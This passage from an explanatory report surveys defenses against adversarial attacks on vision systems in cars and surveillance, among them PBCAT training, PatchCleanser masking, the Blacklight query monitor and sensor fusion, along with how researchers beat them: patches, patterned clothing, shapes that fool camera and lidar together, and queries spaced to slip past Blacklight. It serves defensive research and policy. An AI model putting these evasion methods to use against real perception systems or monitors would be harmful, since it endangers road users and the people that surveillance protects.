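One common reason is that a defense can make the gradient unreliable without moving the boundary between labels. A white-box attack that follows the gradient then fails, even though a small change to the input would still flip the label. A black-box attack doesn't need the gradient, so the standard test includes Square Attack, the query method from the section on image-recognition services. One defense on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 18.50% in the standard test. Running Square Attack 30 times, along with one more gradient attack, cut it to 7.40%.

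Defenders can also tune a model to pass a fixed test. RobustBench therefore accepts adaptive attacks, which other researchers tailor to a particular defense, and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Adaptive attacks lowered one defense's measured accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

An attacker can also exceed the limit the model trained on. The attacks on commercial vision-language models, for example, allowed changes twice as large as the CIFAR limit.

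### Why robustness to small changes doesn't stop a patch

A patch breaks the limit completely, because it can turn a black pixel white. It also leaves most of the image alone.

The toy model from the first section shows why training for one attack may not help with the other. The worst small perturbation lowers its score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Adversarial training therefore favors a model for which this sum is small, and the easiest way to shrink it is to ignore pixels that contribute little. Suppose training leaves weights of 0.1 on 200 pixels in the middle of the sign and zero everywhere else. The sum is then 20, so a small perturbation lowers the score by at most 0.2, and a stop sign that scored 0.4 is still recognized.

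Suppose a patch covers those 200 pixels, 2% of the image, and changes each by 0.5. It lowers the hardened model's score by 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10, but would have lowered the original model's score by only 1. Real networks are less extreme, but a model that relies on fewer features can be more vulnerable to an attack on any one of them.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested adversarially trained models against simulated eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers. The most robust face-recognition model was less than 40% accurate against strong versions of the eyeglass attack and less than 70% accurate on ordinary faces, about 20 points worse than the original model. On stop signs, the best adversarially trained model stayed below 50% against the stronger attacks. The same models did much better against small perturbations,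 the kind of attack they had been trained to resist. Wu and colleagues got much better results by training on images with an adversarial rectangle pasted in.

Results for detectors are less consistent. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three detectors in three ways and then attacked each with full access. The table shows average precision for detecting people under attacks using a square patch and two kinds of patterned clothing.

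| Detector | Training | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Small changes | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | Small changes | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
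| DN-DETR | Small changes | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

Training on small changes helped Faster R-CNN against all three attacks, but it made FCOS worse against the patch and left DN-DETR unable to withstand the clothing attack. Some robustness can carry over, but developers can't count on it.

PBCAT trains on both kinds of change at once. It puts a patch at a random place on an object, keeps the half of the patch where the gradient is largest, and adds a faint perturbation to the whole image. Both parts matter. When trained with plain square patches alone, Faster R-CNN scored 35.4% against the patch attack, no better than with ordinary training, and under 2% against the clothing. Making the training patches much larger also made the results worse, perhaps because they covered the objects the model was supposed to learn.

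In this case, the defense lowered average precision on ordinary pictures of people only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%, and reusing gradients kept the training time close to normal. These figures come from digital images, though. For printed clothing, the evidence from Li and colleagues is four videos, in which the hardened detector found the wearer in most frames.

### Masking every place a patch could be

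Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because a stronger attack may still defeat it. A certified defense provides a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's answer on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this for patch attacks and works with any classifier.

The defender first assumes a maximum patch size and chooses a set of masks, which are blank squares placed so that at least one fully covers the patch wherever it appears. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighboring masks start s pixels apart, each mask has to be p + s − 1 pixels wide, or a patch could straddle two masks without fitting under either. For a 5-pixel patch on a 32-pixel-wide image, 9-pixel masks starting 5 pixels apart require six positions in each direction, or 36 masks.

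The program then classifies the image once under each mask:

1. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all the answers with two masks match the minority answer, it returns that one.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the majority answer.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can make the program return a wrong answer. At least one mask covers the patch completely, and the result is the same as masking the clean image, which the classifier labels correctly, so the first answers can't all be wrong. A wrong minority answer fails the second check because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority is wrong, the mask that covers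 the patch gives a correct minority answer, which passes the check wherever the second mask is placed.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. The table combines results from Xiang and colleagues, a later comparison in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and a test on German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

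| Images | Patch, share of image | Accuracy with no defense or attack | Accuracy with defense, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.8% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 84.8% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| Traffic signs, normal training | 2.4% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| Traffic signs, training with masks | 2.4% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

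The defense lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by about one percentage point. At first it certified almost no traffic signs, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the number. In one of the networks that Saxena and colleagues trained normally, the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and the defense certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

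They fixed much of this by training the classifier on signs with pairs of masks on them, and by putting extra masks over the center. The proof still holds because the masking procedure is the same. Accuracy against actual adversarial patches also rose, from 74.6% with normal training to 85.7%. The model with no defense scored 76.6%, so the defense with normal training had made accuracy slightly worse. These patches were digital, and Saxena and colleagues had computed them to fool the undefended model.

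The larger drawback is the added computing time. With 36 masks, the classifier has to run at least 36 times per image, and up to 666 times when the answers differ. A car that processes 20 frames a second has 50 milliseconds for each frame. Unless its hardware can do many runs in parallel, that leaves 1.4 milliseconds per run in the best case and less than 0.1 in the worst.

Lyu and colleagues propose a single round of masking instead, and report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. That figure is doubtful for two reasons. Their formula gives 1,176 masks for the reported setting, which means more runs than the older method's worst case. The voting rule also seems to have a gap. Each patch position lies under exactly six masks, so when the answers disagree, the program returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. If the patch left one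 more answer correct, the right label would get seven votes and the program would return the wrong majority label.

A valid certificate rules out every attack within its assumptions, but an attacker can use a larger patch or several patches that it doesn't cover. The proof can cover these too if the defender plans for them and accepts larger masks or more runs. The eyeglass frames that Wu and colleagues tested covered 6.5% of the image, more than twice the largest patch in the table. Another limitation is that PatchCleanser protects classifiers, while cars and surveillance cameras mostly use detectors. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to images with several labels, but Li and colleagues say that certified methods for detectors still handle only tiny perturbations and run slowly.

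### Watching for near-identical queries

A company that sells image recognition online can also check its traffic for signs of an attack. To estimate a gradient or follow a decision boundary, an attacker has to send thousands of nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary customers would do.

Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, detects these near-duplicates without comparing every new picture with every old one. It rounds the pixel values to remove tiny changes, then turns many overlapping stretches of pixels into short codes and keeps a small selection of them as the picture's fingerprint. Pictures from the same attack share many codes, while unrelated pictures share almost none. If a new fingerprint overlaps enough with a stored one, the service rejects the query. Spreading an attack over several accounts doesn't help, because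 Blacklight compares pictures regardless of which account sent them.

Blacklight detected all eight query attacks in its developers' tests, often after only a few queries, and stopped each from finishing. It doesn't change the model, so accuracy on accepted pictures stays the same. However, the service must store fingerprints of past queries and may reject honest customers who send near-duplicates, such as frames from one video.

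In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues first sent queries to learn how different two pictures had to be to avoid rejection. They then adjusted existing attacks to keep their queries at least that far apart while still making progress. Against Blacklight and similar defenses, success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several sets of images. The attack relied on learning about the defense from its rejections. A service could return plausible false answers instead of rejecting queries, but honest customers flagged by mistake would then get false answers too.

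Monitoring also doesn't help against an attacker who doesn't query the target. The altered pictures that fooled commercial vision-language models were made using surrogate models, and the service received each picture only once. Printed patterns don't pass through a customer account.

### Checking one sensor against another

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, such as a camera, lidar and thermal imaging. It helps most when an attack affects only one sensor and another can measure the same thing. Lidar can still detect a car covered in a confusing pattern, and a camera can still detect a pedestrian whose lidar points have vanished. Lidar helps little with altered road signs, because a sign with a false speed limit has the same shape as a real one.

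When sensors disagree, the software must still decide whether an object is there. As the striped-truck example showed, an object is harder to hide if the software accepts a detection from either sensor than if it requires both to agree. But accepting either one also lets an attacker create a false obstacle by fooling whichever sensor is weaker.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues changed the shape of objects such as a traffic cone to fool both sensors at once. One change can do this because an object's shape affects both where laser pulses bounce off it and how light and shadow fall on it. The attack hid objects from fused camera-and-lidar perception more than 90% of the time. The researchers also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real sensors. In simulation, a car running industry-grade driving software hit the object every time. The attack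 was white-box, but the shapes also transferred between fusion systems.

In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues used the shape of a patch to hide people from ordinary-camera and thermal detectors at the same time, which worked in about 70% of cases. Shape works in both studies because it is one of the few properties that all these sensors record.

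Fusion can even spread an error. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues put an adversarial object on a car's roof and hid the whole car from detectors that combined camera and lidar data. The attacks succeeded mostly through the camera input. Some of the fused systems also reported false objects far from the car because they matched corrupted image features to the wrong 3D locations. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that fusion can amplify an attack, and Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI lists fragile fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

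A second sensor makes an attack harder, mainly because the attacker must find a change that both sensors register. The extra sensor adds hardware and processing to every machine, and the strongest evidence against this defense comes from attackers with inside knowledge of the system.

### Learning the pattern and asking a person

Once defenders have seen an attack, they can retrain the model on it. The narrowest version teaches a detector to recognize adversarial patches as a category of object. Li and colleagues tested one such defense, Adversarial YOLO, against an attacker who knew about it. The defense raised average precision under the patch attack from 37.3% to 39.0%, but lowered it on ordinary pictures from 96.2% to 90.0%. Average precision against patterned clothing stayed below 1%.

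This fits the worry that if developers retrain drones on painted trucks, the other side can change the pattern faster than developers can collect pictures of it. PBCAT did better because its training patches changed constantly to exploit the model's current weaknesses. The resulting model was robust to clothing patterns it had never trained on.

A person who confirms the machine's decisions needs to notice only that the label is wrong, not the perturbation that caused the error. They can correct the label "speed limit" on a stop sign if there is time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), reviewed 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. At 60 kilometers per hour, a car covers about 45 meters in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to brake.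 In many of these studies the car warned the driver, but a car that has missed a sign can't give that warning.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked participants to look for objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who confirms thousands of correct labels for every attack is closer to the second situation. Attacks that hide an object are even harder to catch, because the system gives the reviewer no detection to check.

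Human review is best suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether a face-recognition match is right. Neither study tested people against adversarial attacks, so their error rate on attacked inputs could be higher or lower.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It explicitly names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control both these inputs and poisoned training data. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

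The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't prescribe an attack to test against. Instead, the Act tasks the European Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks. Until those exist, a provider could test with a weak attack or a poor surrogate model and report a reassuring result. The leaderboard's tailored attacks were meant to solve the same problem.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

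Many of the systems in the earlier cases fall outside Article 15. The Act exempts AI used only for military purposes. Cars and civil aircraft come under their own safety laws, which the EU must align with the Act's requirements when it updates them. UN Regulation No. 155 already requires car manufacturers to assess cyber risks and test their security measures before a model goes on sale. It has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024, but it doesn't require a test with altered road signs.

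The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a specific duty in its rules on surveillance. Under Article 14, at least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. This check guards against false matches but doesn't help when the camera never detects a person.
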